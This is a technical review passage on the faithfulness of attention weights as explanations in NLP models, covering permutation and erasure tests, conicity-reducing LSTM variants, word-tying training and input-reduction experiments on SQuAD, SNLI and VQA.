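Making a trained network's attention weights uniform often hurt performance far more than training with uniform weights from the start. On the Multi30k translation dataset, a network trained with uniform weights reached a BLEU score of 20.9, two-thirds of the normal score. A network trained with learned attention fell to 1.9 when its weights were made uniform after training.

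### How the hypothesis reaches the classifier

In each SNLI pair, the sentence that may or may not follow is the hypothesis, and the other is the premise. Vashishth and colleagues encode the two sentences separately and use the final state of the hypothesis as the query q. The attention layer then weights the hidden states of the premise, and the classifier receives only their weighted sum:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, summed over the words of the premise

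The hypothesis affects c only through the weights αᵢ. If they are all 1/n, c is the plain average of the premise's hidden states, whatever the hypothesis is. The model must then predict entailment with no information about the hypothesis.

Accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9%, which is chance level, since the most common of the three labels accounts for 34.3% of the pairs in Jain and Wallace's test set. Permuting the attention weights gives 34.7%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset drawn from several genres, accuracy falls to 34.5% when the model is trained with uniform weights.

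In question answering, uniform weights likewise prevent the model from using the question. On the simplest bAbI task, a model trained with uniform weights is still right about half the time, presumably because the short stories mention few places. In translation, uniform weights still give the decoder an average of the whole source sentence, which may be why the model loses only part of its performance on Multi30k.

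The collapse on SNLI therefore results from the network's architecture. Disconnecting the hypothesis would ruin accuracy whichever premise words the model had attended to. A fairer comparison with classification would also feed the final state of the hypothesis directly to the classifier, then measure how much the learned weights add.

### Necessary attention with an irrelevant top word

A model can depend entirely on its attention weights even when the top-weighted word contributes almost nothing. In a made-up example, a model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from the premise "the dog sleeps", and an output above 0.5 means yes. The evidence scores are 0.2 for "the", 4 for "dog" and −4 for "sleeps".

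| | "An animal rests" | "The dog runs" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on "the", "dog", "sleeps" | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Output with these weights | 0.715 | 0.336 |
| Output with uniform weights | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Output after erasing the weight on "the" | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The model is right about both hypotheses with its own weights, but with uniform weights it gives the same answer to both and is right about only one. Across the six possible orderings of the weights, it is right half the time. Both of Vashishth and colleagues' tests would therefore put this model at chance, which correctly shows that it needs its attention. But both heatmaps highlight "the", and erasing that weight only makes the correct verdicts more confident. The useful information is in the smaller weights, which shift between "dog" and "sleeps" depending on the hypothesis.

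Real networks can also use attention weights to pass on information that the highlighted words do not contain. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this a combinatorial shortcut in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* In the extreme case, a network could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and the classifier could predict the sentiment from the position alone.

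To demonstrate the effect, Bai and colleagues added the letters A, B, C and D to every IMDb review. The attention layer had access to the whole review, but it could put weight only on these four letters and the first five words. Every review contained the same letters, so they carried no information about sentiment. In a network that simply summed the weighted vectors, A still got 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where the other three letters together got 93.4%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network came to use A for positive reviews because the letter's word vector happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

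The design encouraged this behavior, because the attention layer had the full review and the classifier had little information from elsewhere. The attention was also measured on training data. Still, this is a single-text task in which attention was essential, and a heatmap of the weights would not show which words in the review mattered. The SNLI models must use the weights this way, since they have no other means of passing information about the hypothesis to the classifier.

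### Do the weights rank words better in pair tasks?

If necessary attention is also faithful, it should agree with other measures of importance better in pair tasks than in classification. Vashishth and colleagues say that it does, based on Serrano and Smith's ΔJS, which compares the effect of erasing the most attended item with that of erasing a random one. In single-text tasks, ΔJS was small even when the two items' attention weights differed considerably. In pair tasks and translation, erasing the top item changed the output substantially more.

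This is better evidence about ranking than the accuracy losses, since it isolates the top item. However, a random item is a weak baseline. Serrano and Smith's more damaging result came from comparing attention with a gradient ranking, and Vashishth and colleagues did not repeat that comparison.

The correlation results are less favorable to attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out correlations were as high on SNLI as the best ones in classification, but mostly lower for question answering. In one of their adversarial examples from SNLI, the premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop, and the hypothesis is that a man is running. The search found quite different weights that changed the output by only 0.002. Randomly permuting the weights can severely reduce a model's accuracy even though, for particular texts, very different weights give the same answer.

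Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used Pearson's correlation instead of τ. For ordinary LSTMs, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.43 to 0.80 on eight single-text datasets. It was 0.58 on SNLI, 0.16 to 0.58 on the four question-answering datasets, and 0.19 on pairs of questions from the website Quora, which the model had to classify as paraphrases or not. Attention therefore generally agreed less with gradients in the tasks that needed it more. Gradients may be a poor standard here, but these figures don't support the idea that attention is more faithful when the task needs it.

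Mohankumar and colleagues also erased hidden states in order of attention until the decision flipped. In question answering, it flipped early. The models tended to attend to the answer itself, which is usually a word in the passage, so erasing it left them unable to give that answer. In paraphrase detection, decisions flipped late, which the researchers attribute to the need to consider the whole sentence. In both tasks the second text reaches the classifier only through attention, so this part of the architecture can't explain the difference. The paraphrase models also gave 23.0% of their attention to punctuation, which made up 11.6% of the tokens. That would be odd if the weights simply marked the words that determine whether two questions mean the same thing.

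### Human judgments of shuffled heatmaps

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge heatmaps from IMDb and bAbI. For each dataset, annotators saw 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with permuted weights, mixed together. They decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction, and agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8). Each column of the table adds up to 100% of the examples of that kind.

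| Prediction and top three words | IMDb, original | IMDb, permuted | bAbI, original | bAbI, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, relevant | 79.5 | 9.5 | 97 | 9.5 |
| Correct, not relevant | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Wrong, relevant | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Wrong, not relevant | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 63.5 |

On IMDb, 74.5% of the permuted examples had a meaningless heatmap and a correct prediction, compared with 14.5% on bAbI. Among permuted examples whose heatmaps the annotators rejected, the models were right 85% of the time on IMDb and 19% on bAbI.

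The original IMDb heatmaps were plausible in 84% of cases, but permuting the weights lowered accuracy only from 91% to 84%. Plausibility was therefore a poor guide to whether the model depended on the highlighted words getting high weights. On bAbI, when permutation happened to leave relevant words with the highest weights, the model was right 43% of the time, more than twice the rate for meaningless heatmaps. Relevance made no such difference on IMDb. The bAbI result is some evidence that the top words matter on that task, but it comes from only about 22 examples.

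Vashishth and colleagues cite this review as an example of attention acting as a gate: "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The highest weights are on "great", "too" and "bad", so the heatmap highlights both positive and negative sentiment without distinguishing them. But any set of nonnegative weights has this limitation, including weights that depend on a second text.

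### Permuting attention in BERT and a transformer

Each layer of a transformer uses self-attention, which computes a separate set of weights over all positions in a text for each position. Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, for tasks on single texts and pairs of texts, and trained another transformer for translation. They then permuted the attention weights in a growing number of layers.

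In "Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks", permuting self-attention weights substantially reduced performance in all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. The paper explains that these weights are relative to a given word, so the gating argument doesn't apply. Unlike an LSTM classifier, BERT has no other means of moving information between words, so permutation disrupts how it builds its hidden states. Since changing the architecture was enough to make single-text classification sensitive to permutation, the earlier findings are harder to attribute to the task.

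In the translation model, permuting the first step of the decoder and the attention connecting it to the encoder did the most damage. Vashishth and colleagues observe that this almost stops information flowing between the two. As with SNLI, blocking an essential connection shows that the network needs it, but not whether the most attended words are decisive.

### Erasing attention during translation

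Serrano and Smith had avoided translation models because of their large vocabularies. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested an LSTM that translates German into English with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They altered the attention weights for one output word at a time and kept the rest of the translation fixed, so that one change could not affect later words. They counted content words separately from function words such as "the" and "is". The table shows how often the model still produced the same word.

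| Alteration | Function words unchanged (%) | Content words unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights permuted | 33 | 6 |
| Weights uniform | 53 | 11 |
| Highest weight erased | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the above leaves the word unchanged | 68 | 21 |
| All weight on the most attended position | 71 | 83 |
| All weight on the last position | 20 | 2 |
| All weights zero | 9 | 0 |

Moradi and colleagues emphasize the fourth row. For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, they found weights that contradicted the original heatmap and still produced the same word. These are minimum figures because the researchers tried only three alterations. They conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's choices.

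For content words, the same results can be read as more favorable to attention. Erasing the most attended position changed 85% of them, and keeping only that position preserved 83%. The size of the vocabulary might explain the first figure, since many erasures could have changed the word, but it can't explain the second. Keeping only the last hidden state preserved just 2%, so an arbitrary position was not enough. The most attended hidden state therefore usually contained most of what the model needed to choose the word. This is more direct evidence of a good ranking than a large drop in BLEU, though also erasing other positions, chosen at random or by gradient, would have made it stronger.

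Function words depend more on the English that the decoder has already written. The marker that ends a sentence stayed the same under at least one contradictory alteration in 94% of cases, so a heatmap does little to explain why a translation stopped too early. Even some content words were easy to predict from the preceding English. The word "bit", for example, stayed the same in 88% of cases. The decoder still needed some information from the source, since only commas stayed the same when all the weights were set to zero.

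In a second study, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) scored models by the share of output words that changed under all three alterations. Content words scored 78% in Czech–English translation and 76% in German–English, while function words scored 33% and 32%. They then trained the models further with an added penalty on the probability of the original word when the weights were altered. This raised the content-word scores to 89% in both language pairs and the function-word scores to 82% and 86%. BLEU also rose slightly, by 0.7 and 0.4.

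The training made the decoder depend more on attention, but it used the same three alterations as the test, so the decoder could score higher by reacting strongly to any disturbance, without attention ranking the source words any better. A penalty on spread-out attention weights roughly halved their entropy, a measure of spread, but left the German–English content-word score at 76% and lowered the Czech–English score to 73%. Moradi and colleagues did not test transformers, but they expected larger models to score worse, because a stronger decoder can predict more of the next words without using the source.

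## Training the encoder so that erasing attended words matters more

Moradi and colleagues changed the training of a translation model's decoder so that its output would depend more on attention. In classifiers, the encoder is more likely to be the cause of weak erasure effects, since models with recurrent encoders needed the most erasure before their decisions flipped. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute the problem to the hidden states of LSTMs, which point in nearly the same direction for a given text, so it hardly matters how the attention layer weights them. They trained two kinds of LSTM without this property and repeated the erasure and permutation tests.

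### Conicity

Their measure of similarity, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

conicity(H) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄), where h̄ = (1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A conicity near 1 means the states lie in a narrow cone. The table shows the calculation for two invented texts of two words each. The same classifier, with θ = (2, −2), processes both.

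| | Nearly parallel states | Perpendicular states |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Mean | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Conicity | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Evidence scores | 1.6 and 2.4 | 2 and −2 |
| Output, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| Output, weights swapped | 0.911 | 0.168 |
| Output after erasing the first state | 0.917 | 0.119 |

The attention layer outputs a weighted average, and any weighted average of two nearly identical vectors is close to both. The prediction therefore stays positive with the nearly parallel states no matter how the weights change, but swapping or erasing a weight makes it negative with the perpendicular states.

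Perpendicular states still have a conicity of 0.71 here because each makes up half of the mean. For n perpendicular states of equal length, conicity is 1/√n, which is 0.02 for a text of 2,188 words. A score therefore has to be compared with a baseline for texts of similar length. Mohankumar and colleagues computed one from vectors with random directions. Across their datasets, the LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, and the random vectors between 0.02 and 0.30.

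Even when conicity is high, though, changing the attention weights can change the prediction. With θ = (0, 10), the nearly parallel states would have evidence scores of 2 and −2, and swapping their weights would flip the decision. Conicity also ignores the lengths of the vectors. In real models, too, higher conicity doesn't always mean lower sensitivity. The LSTM for the diabetes task had a conicity of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for anemia, yet Jain and Wallace found that positive diabetes predictions were the most sensitive to altered attention.

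### Two ways to spread the hidden states

The first remedy, the Orthogonal LSTM, changes the network itself. At each word it computes a hidden state ĥₜ as usual, then removes the part that points along sₜ, the sum of the earlier hidden states:

hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ · sₜ)/(sₜ · sₜ)] sₜ

If the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and the new one is (1, 0.5), the network keeps only (0, 0.5).

The second, the Diversity LSTM, is an ordinary LSTM with a different training loss:

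L = −log p(correct answer) + λ · conicity(H)

The constant λ controls how strongly training penalizes similar hidden states. Mohankumar and colleagues set it to 0.5 for most datasets, 0.2 for CNN and 0.1 for SNLI.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in parentheses. The fourth column is for a network that processes each word separately before attention, and the last column gives the conicity of random vectors. QQP is a set of question pairs from Quora.

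| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Each word separately | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 | (0.25) |
| IMDb | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.3 | (0.08) |
| Yelp | 95.6 (0.53) | 96.0 (0.18) | 95.4 (0.06) | 92.9 | (0.14) |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 87.1 (0.12) | 92.0 (0.08) | 85.4 | (0.02) |
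| SNLI | 78.2 (0.56) | 76.5 (0.27) | 77.0 (0.12) | 75.4 | (0.27) |
| QQP | 78.7 (0.59) | 78.6 (0.33) | 78.4 (0.04) | 77.8 | (0.30) |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 99.1 (0.56) | 99.9 (0.22) | 100.0 (0.07) | 42.0 | (0.19) |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 40.1 (0.48) | 56.1 (0.21) | 40.2 (0.05) | 33.2 | (0.12) |
| CNN | 63.1 (0.45) | 54.3 (0.07) | 58.2 (0.06) | 37.4 | (0.04) |

Most of the differences in accuracy are small, but on CNN the Diversity LSTM lost about 5 points and the Orthogonal LSTM about 9. On SST and IMDb, neither modified LSTM was noticeably better than the network that processes words separately, so someone who wants meaningful attention on those two tasks could use that network instead. The case for the modified LSTMs is stronger on Yelp and question answering, where the simple network is clearly worse.

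### Erasure, permutation and the words that attention picks

Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention until the model's decision changed, then did the same in random order for comparison. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's decision changed only after they had erased a large share of the hidden states in order of attention, while the decisions of both modified LSTMs changed much sooner. Randomly permuting the attention weights also made little difference to the ordinary LSTM's output on several datasets, but it greatly changed the outputs of the modified LSTMs.

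Part of this may follow from the conicity penalty. When all the hidden states have the same length, conicity is proportional to the length of their plain average, so the penalty pushes that average towards zero. The evidence scores then also average about zero. Suppose a text has four words, and the most attended one has a weight of 0.7 and an evidence score of 3. The other three scores must add up to −3. If each is −1, with a weight of 0.1, the output is 0.858, and erasing the top weight lowers it to 0.269. The decision flips even if none of those three words is a reason for the opposite verdict, because training pushed their hidden states to cancel out the first one.

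The Diversity LSTM's conicity was below that of random vectors on seven of the fourteen tasks, which suggests that its hidden states partly cancelled. But the Orthogonal LSTM's decisions also flipped after few words were erased, and its design does not push states to cancel. It only makes each new state perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones. Cancellation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

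Hidden states can also differ from one another without each representing the word at its position. An encoder could have low conicity and still store the evidence from "dreadful" at the position of "was". To test whether attention fell on useful words, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to extract a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the answer. On SST, the ordinary LSTM gave 35% of its attention to these extracts, which made up 24% of the text. The Diversity LSTM gave 62% to extracts that made up 17.5%. The extracts' share of attention rose on all eight single-text datasets, but on Amazon it rose only from 35% to 40% while the extracts grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so their attention relative to length fell.

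Punctuation's share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 23.0% to 3.4% on QQP. On Amazon it fell from 34.0% to 13.8%, still more than punctuation's 10.5% share of the tokens. Attention also agreed better with gradients. The average Pearson correlation between them rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on QQP, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs on 200 examples per dataset, with three people judging each example. They chose the heatmap that better explained the prediction, and could skip an example if they had no clear preference. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap in 72.3% of cases on Yelp, 62.2% on SNLI, 88.4% on QQP and 99.0% on the simplest bAbI task. These preferences measure plausibility, since a heatmap that gives little weight to commas will look better to a reader whether or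 not the model relies on them.

### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, blame the training task. A classifier earns nothing for remembering which word it read at each position, so its encoder is free to discard that information and fill the hidden states with a verdict on the whole text. They tried four ways of keeping the word in its hidden state, on bidirectional LSTMs for six of Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks:

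- concatenation, which attaches the word's embedding eₜ to its hidden state;
- a residual connection, which adds the embedding to the hidden state;
- tying, which adds a penalty of (δ/n) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖² to the loss, where δ sets the strength of the penalty;
- masked-word training, which hides 15% of the words and makes the encoder predict them as a second task.

The table gives F1 in percent with learned additive attention, followed by the change when Tutek and Šnajder permuted the trained weights.

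| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.7, −4.7 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.9, −2.6 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9, −14.1 | 91.3, −28.2 | 91.4, −43.2 | 91.5, −66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3, −13.4 | 88.3, −14.0 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 92.8, −22.2 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

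Tying lowered F1 by about a point on most tasks and made the models depend far more on which words they attended to. Concatenation had almost no effect except on 20 Newsgroups, and the residual connection gave similar results. This is some evidence against the idea that lost word information is the cause, because on SST the residual connection raised the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than tying did (4.9). So an encoder can preserve the word and still copy the prediction to every position for the classifier to use, though tying leaves less room for these copies.

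A more direct check than conicity supports this. Tutek and Šnajder computed the prediction the classifier would make if all the attention were on a single word. This is the sigmoid of the word's evidence score plus the classifier's constant. In an ordinary model, most words of an SST sentence gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence, as in toy model A. Averaged over the words of correctly classified texts, this probability was 0.71 for the ordinary model, 0.69 with a residual connection and 0.59 with tying, where 0.5 is neutral. On AG News, tying lowered it from 0.89 to 0.62.

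Some of the F1 losses exaggerate the change in the model's behavior. With dot-product attention, the tied anemia model's F1 fell from 91.0 to 0 under uniform weights because it no longer identified any positive cases. When the hidden states of neutral words are near the decision boundary, their unweighted average is too, and a slight bias can put every text on the same side.

The effect also seems to weaken in deeper encoders. In preliminary tests on IMDb, permuting attention lowered the tied model's score by 43.3 points with one LSTM layer, 41.1 with two and 21.3 with three. The ordinary model's score fell by 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points. Masked-word training didn't follow this pattern, and the three-layer model trained this way lost almost all of its F1.

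Tutek and Šnajder conclude that tying or masked-word training makes attention more faithful, though "by no means foolproof". Their definition of faithfulness requires attention to fall on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The permutation results, which don't depend on that definition, show that the weights matter more but not that they rank the words well.

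### A faster flip is not necessarily a better ranking

An early flip can also indicate a fragile model, as in Serrano and Smith's classifiers without an encoder. Mohankumar and colleagues compared attention with a random ranking, but not with the gradient or product rankings that had outperformed attention in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

Chrysostomou and Aletras did make that comparison in another modified model. They multiplied each weighted hidden state by a learned score s that depends only on the word and not on its context, so the classifier receives Σᵢ αᵢsᵢhᵢ. They then deleted words from the input. With the simplest version of the scores, the average share of words that they had to delete from the LSTM's input changed as follows:

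| Ranking | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM with word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 56% | 48% |
| Gradient | 44% | 21% |
| Attention × gradient | 44% | 20% |

Attention improved with the modification but fell further behind another ranking, which needs less than half as many deletions in the new model. Someone who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that the modification had made attention a better explanation. Deleting just the top word by attention flipped fewer decisions than before (4.8% against 6.2%). The comparison somewhat disadvantages attention, because in this model α is only part of the number that multiplies a hidden state. Unlike the attention weight, the gradient takes the word score into account.

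The same caution applies to Chrysostomou and Aletras's report that their product ranking beat leave-one-out scores and two gradient methods in 40 of 50 cases. They computed the product ranking on the modified models and the other rankings on unmodified ones. They also found that the other methods usually needed fewer deletions when run on the modified models. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) tested a different training objective on transformers and reports fewer deletions in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and ranking. When nearly every ranking improves, the improvement is probably due in large part to the model.

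Jukić and colleagues found something similar without deleting any words. They trained the type of BiLSTM that Jain and Wallace used, adding either the conicity penalty or tying, and compared four importance methods that don't use attention weights as scores. On SST, the average Pearson correlation between methods rose from 0.65 to 0.90 with the conicity penalty and to 0.86 with tying. On IMDb, tying raised it from 0.72 to 0.80, but the conicity penalty lowered it to 0.64. A model may therefore be harder to explain by any method when its hidden states mix information from different words, and some of the disagreement between attention and gradients in the original experiments may have arisen because both were unreliable.

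### Changing the model to suit the explanation

These experiments are better evidence about why altering the weights had weak effects than the earlier comparisons between recurrent and simpler encoders. The researchers kept the LSTM and the attention layer but changed how alike or how word-specific the hidden states were, and altering the weights then had a larger effect. We would expect this if the encoder was responsible for the weak effects. The experiments don't rule out a contribution from redundant wording in the texts, which none of the training methods removes.

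Retraining doesn't explain the original model's predictions, because the Diversity LSTM's heatmap describes only the Diversity LSTM. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a patient can't learn this from a new classifier with clearer attention, even if the new one flags the same patient. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already shown with their imitation models that two networks can agree closely on their predictions while attending to different positions. If retraining turned toy model A into toy model B, B's dependence on "dreadful" would be no reason to trust A's heatmap.

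The objection no longer applies if the hospital replaces the old classifier with the new one, because the heatmap then describes the model in use. The remaining question is whether retraining is worthwhile. Bastings and Filippova put "improve" in quotation marks when they describe this line of work, and would have a developer leave the model alone and apply a gradient or deletion method to it. However, Jukić and colleagues' results suggest that such methods may also work better on a retrained model. They chose the strongest penalty that lowered F1 on validation data by no more than 3 points, so the small loss of accuracy they report is partly a result of that limit.

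## Deleting words until the input is nonsense

Jain and Wallace judged attention by its agreement with gradients and deletion, and Bastings and Filippova recommend that developers use those methods instead of attention. Both positions assume that a word mattered little if the model makes the same prediction without it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues had tested that assumption before the dispute began, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), which Jain and Wallace cite, as do Serrano and Smith. They deleted the lowest-scoring words from questions one after another, often until only one or two remained. The models' answers stayed the same, usually with about the same confidence.

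### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction. It is a loop:

1. Score every word by how much the probability of the predicted answer would fall without it.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again.
4. Continue until the next deletion would change the prediction, and keep the text from just before that deletion.

The score in step 1 is

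g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer y for the text x. This is a leave-one-out score that keeps its sign. To save computation, Feng and colleagues approximate it by the product of embedding and gradient that Jain and Wallace later used without its sign. In input reduction the sign matters, because a word whose deletion makes the model more confident has a negative score and goes first.

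The flip tests of Nguyen and of Serrano and Smith remove the highest-ranked items first, to see whether the decision changes without them. Input reduction starts with the lowest-ranked words and tests whether the supposedly important ones are enough on their own. If the scores are good and the model is sensible, a person should be able to see why the remaining words lead to that answer.

Feng and colleagues tried this on three tasks that pair a short text with something else: SQuAD, where the model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph; SNLI; and VQA, a set of questions about images. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the hypothesis, which all three models encoded with an LSTM. They also used a beam search, which explores several low-scoring deletions at each step, to find the shortest version. The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30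 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues report similar results for tasks with a single text, including sentiment classification.

The search accounts for some of the model's confidence in its answers to nonsensical questions, since at every step it deletes the words whose removal lowers that confidence least. The results therefore show that deleting a few words from a normal question can usually produce a nonsensical one that the model still answers confidently, but not that the model is equally confident about any broken question.

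### The Broncos question

In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl, while the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model answers the question below with "Stanford University" and keeps that answer as words are deleted from the question. The table shows four stages of the reduction, with the model's confidence in the first and last word of its answer.

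| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

"Broncos" has the lowest score in the full question, so it is removed first. The remaining words don't identify the team. Feng and colleagues attribute this problem to the model, which should become less confident without the word, rather than to the scoring method. A leave-one-out heatmap would correctly leave "Broncos" unshaded, because the model gives the same answer without it.

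The word may still matter to the model, even though deleting "Broncos" doesn't change the answer. Suppose someone asks the same question about the Panthers. Without the team's name, the two questions are identical, so the model must answer "Stanford University" to both. If it answers the full Panthers question correctly, then the name determines which answer it gives, and "Stanford University" is its answer when the question names no team. If it answers "Stanford University" to the full Panthers question, it may well be ignoring the name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would distinguish these two cases, whereas deleting the word gives the same result in both.

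If an attention heatmap highlighted "Broncos", it would disagree with the leave-one-out scores, which would lower its score on Jain and Wallace's correlation test. In the first case, though, the heatmap would have highlighted the word that separates the two answers. Attention erasure is less exposed to this problem because the encoder processes the complete question before the experimenter changes any weight. Input deletion can also produce the opposite error, in which a prediction changes only because the shortened text is odd.

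The scores are also unstable. Another example is a question about what company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. After "contest" is deleted, "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score of the remaining words. After "QuickBooks" is deleted next, "advertisement" has the lowest score and is the next word deleted. A word's score can therefore depend heavily on which other words are present, even low-scoring ones. Feng and colleagues use the term second-order sensitivity for cases like this, where a deletion hardly changes the prediction but can completely change the explanation.

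### Can people answer the reduced questions?

To check that the reduced texts were nonsense, Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. Since input reduction preserves the prediction, the models also answered every reduced example correctly. Other workers compared each reduced text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random, and chose the better shortening of the original. The last two columns show both tests repeated after extra training, which is described below. Accuracy is in percent, except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

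| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reduced | Preferred to random (%) | Accuracy, reduced, after training | Preferred to random, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 | 51.61 | 62.75 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 | 32.37 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 | 50.50 | 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 | 63.90 | 56.92 |
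| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 | 51.85 | 61.88 |

On SQuAD and SNLI, people found the reduced texts little better than random ones, and sometimes worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. That is too strong for SNLI, where people averaged 47% accuracy over the three classes, well below their 69% on the original sentences but above the 33% they would get by guessing.

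### Overconfidence and training against it

Feng and colleagues attribute these results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability on well-formed questions. It never rewards low confidence on a question that consists of the word "did", so the model's confidence on such an out-of-distribution input may mean very little. Networks also tend to become more overconfident late in training. To test whether the SQuAD model had trained for too long, the researchers ran input reduction on versions saved after each pass through the training data, and the early versions behaved much the same.

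Their remedy was to fine-tune each model on its own reduced examples, by maximizing

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over normal training examples x and rewards correct answers. The second runs over reduced examples x̃ and rewards entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely, so this term trains the model to be uncertain about nonsense. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

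After fine-tuning, reductions on SQuAD stopped at an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and accuracy rose slightly, from 77.41% to 78.03%. The average length rose from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA, with almost no change in accuracy. For example, before fine-tuning, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", while the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. After fine-tuning, the reduction stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

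Longer reductions are only weak evidence of a better model, because the training penalized confidence on the kind of text the test produces. The human results are more convincing, especially the rise from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not lengthen the reductions, so the benefit did not come from exposure to short inputs alone.

### Whether the leftover words carry a signal

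Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt that overconfidence is the right explanation. Other researchers had found that the confidence of pretrained transformers matches their accuracy better than that of older models, including on text from unfamiliar sources. If poor confidence estimates were the cause, these models should need more of the question to give the same answer. But SQuAD questions could be cut from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, another pretrained transformer. In 85% of cases BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original.

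That last figure supports Feng and colleagues at least as well as it supports their critics, because a model may be well calibrated on real questions from a new source and still be far too confident when the input is a single word.

Longpre and colleagues have better evidence that the remaining words are not arbitrary. The words kept by models trained from different random seeds overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for random deletions. A model trained on one dataset also did much better on questions reduced by a model trained on another than on randomly shortened ones, closing about 47% of the performance gap between randomly shortened and full questions. Feng and colleagues had seen something similar on SNLI, where a second model with a different architecture gave the same prediction for 81.3% of the reduced examples. When Longpre and colleagues tried a simplified version of the entropy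 training, F1 on unfamiliar datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points, though the effect varied a lot between datasets.

The two explanations are compatible. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, a question about the United Kingdom's last news cinema shrinks to "news". That word is a useful clue for finding the answer in the paragraph, but a model can use it and still be overconfident.

On SQuAD, though, the most common reduced question was the empty string, at 40%. In those cases the model gives its original answer, right or wrong, from the paragraph alone, and the Broncos argument applies to the whole question. The model has only one answer to an empty question about a given paragraph. If it answers a second question about that paragraph differently, it must be using the words of the second question, even though deleting every word of the first left its answer unchanged.

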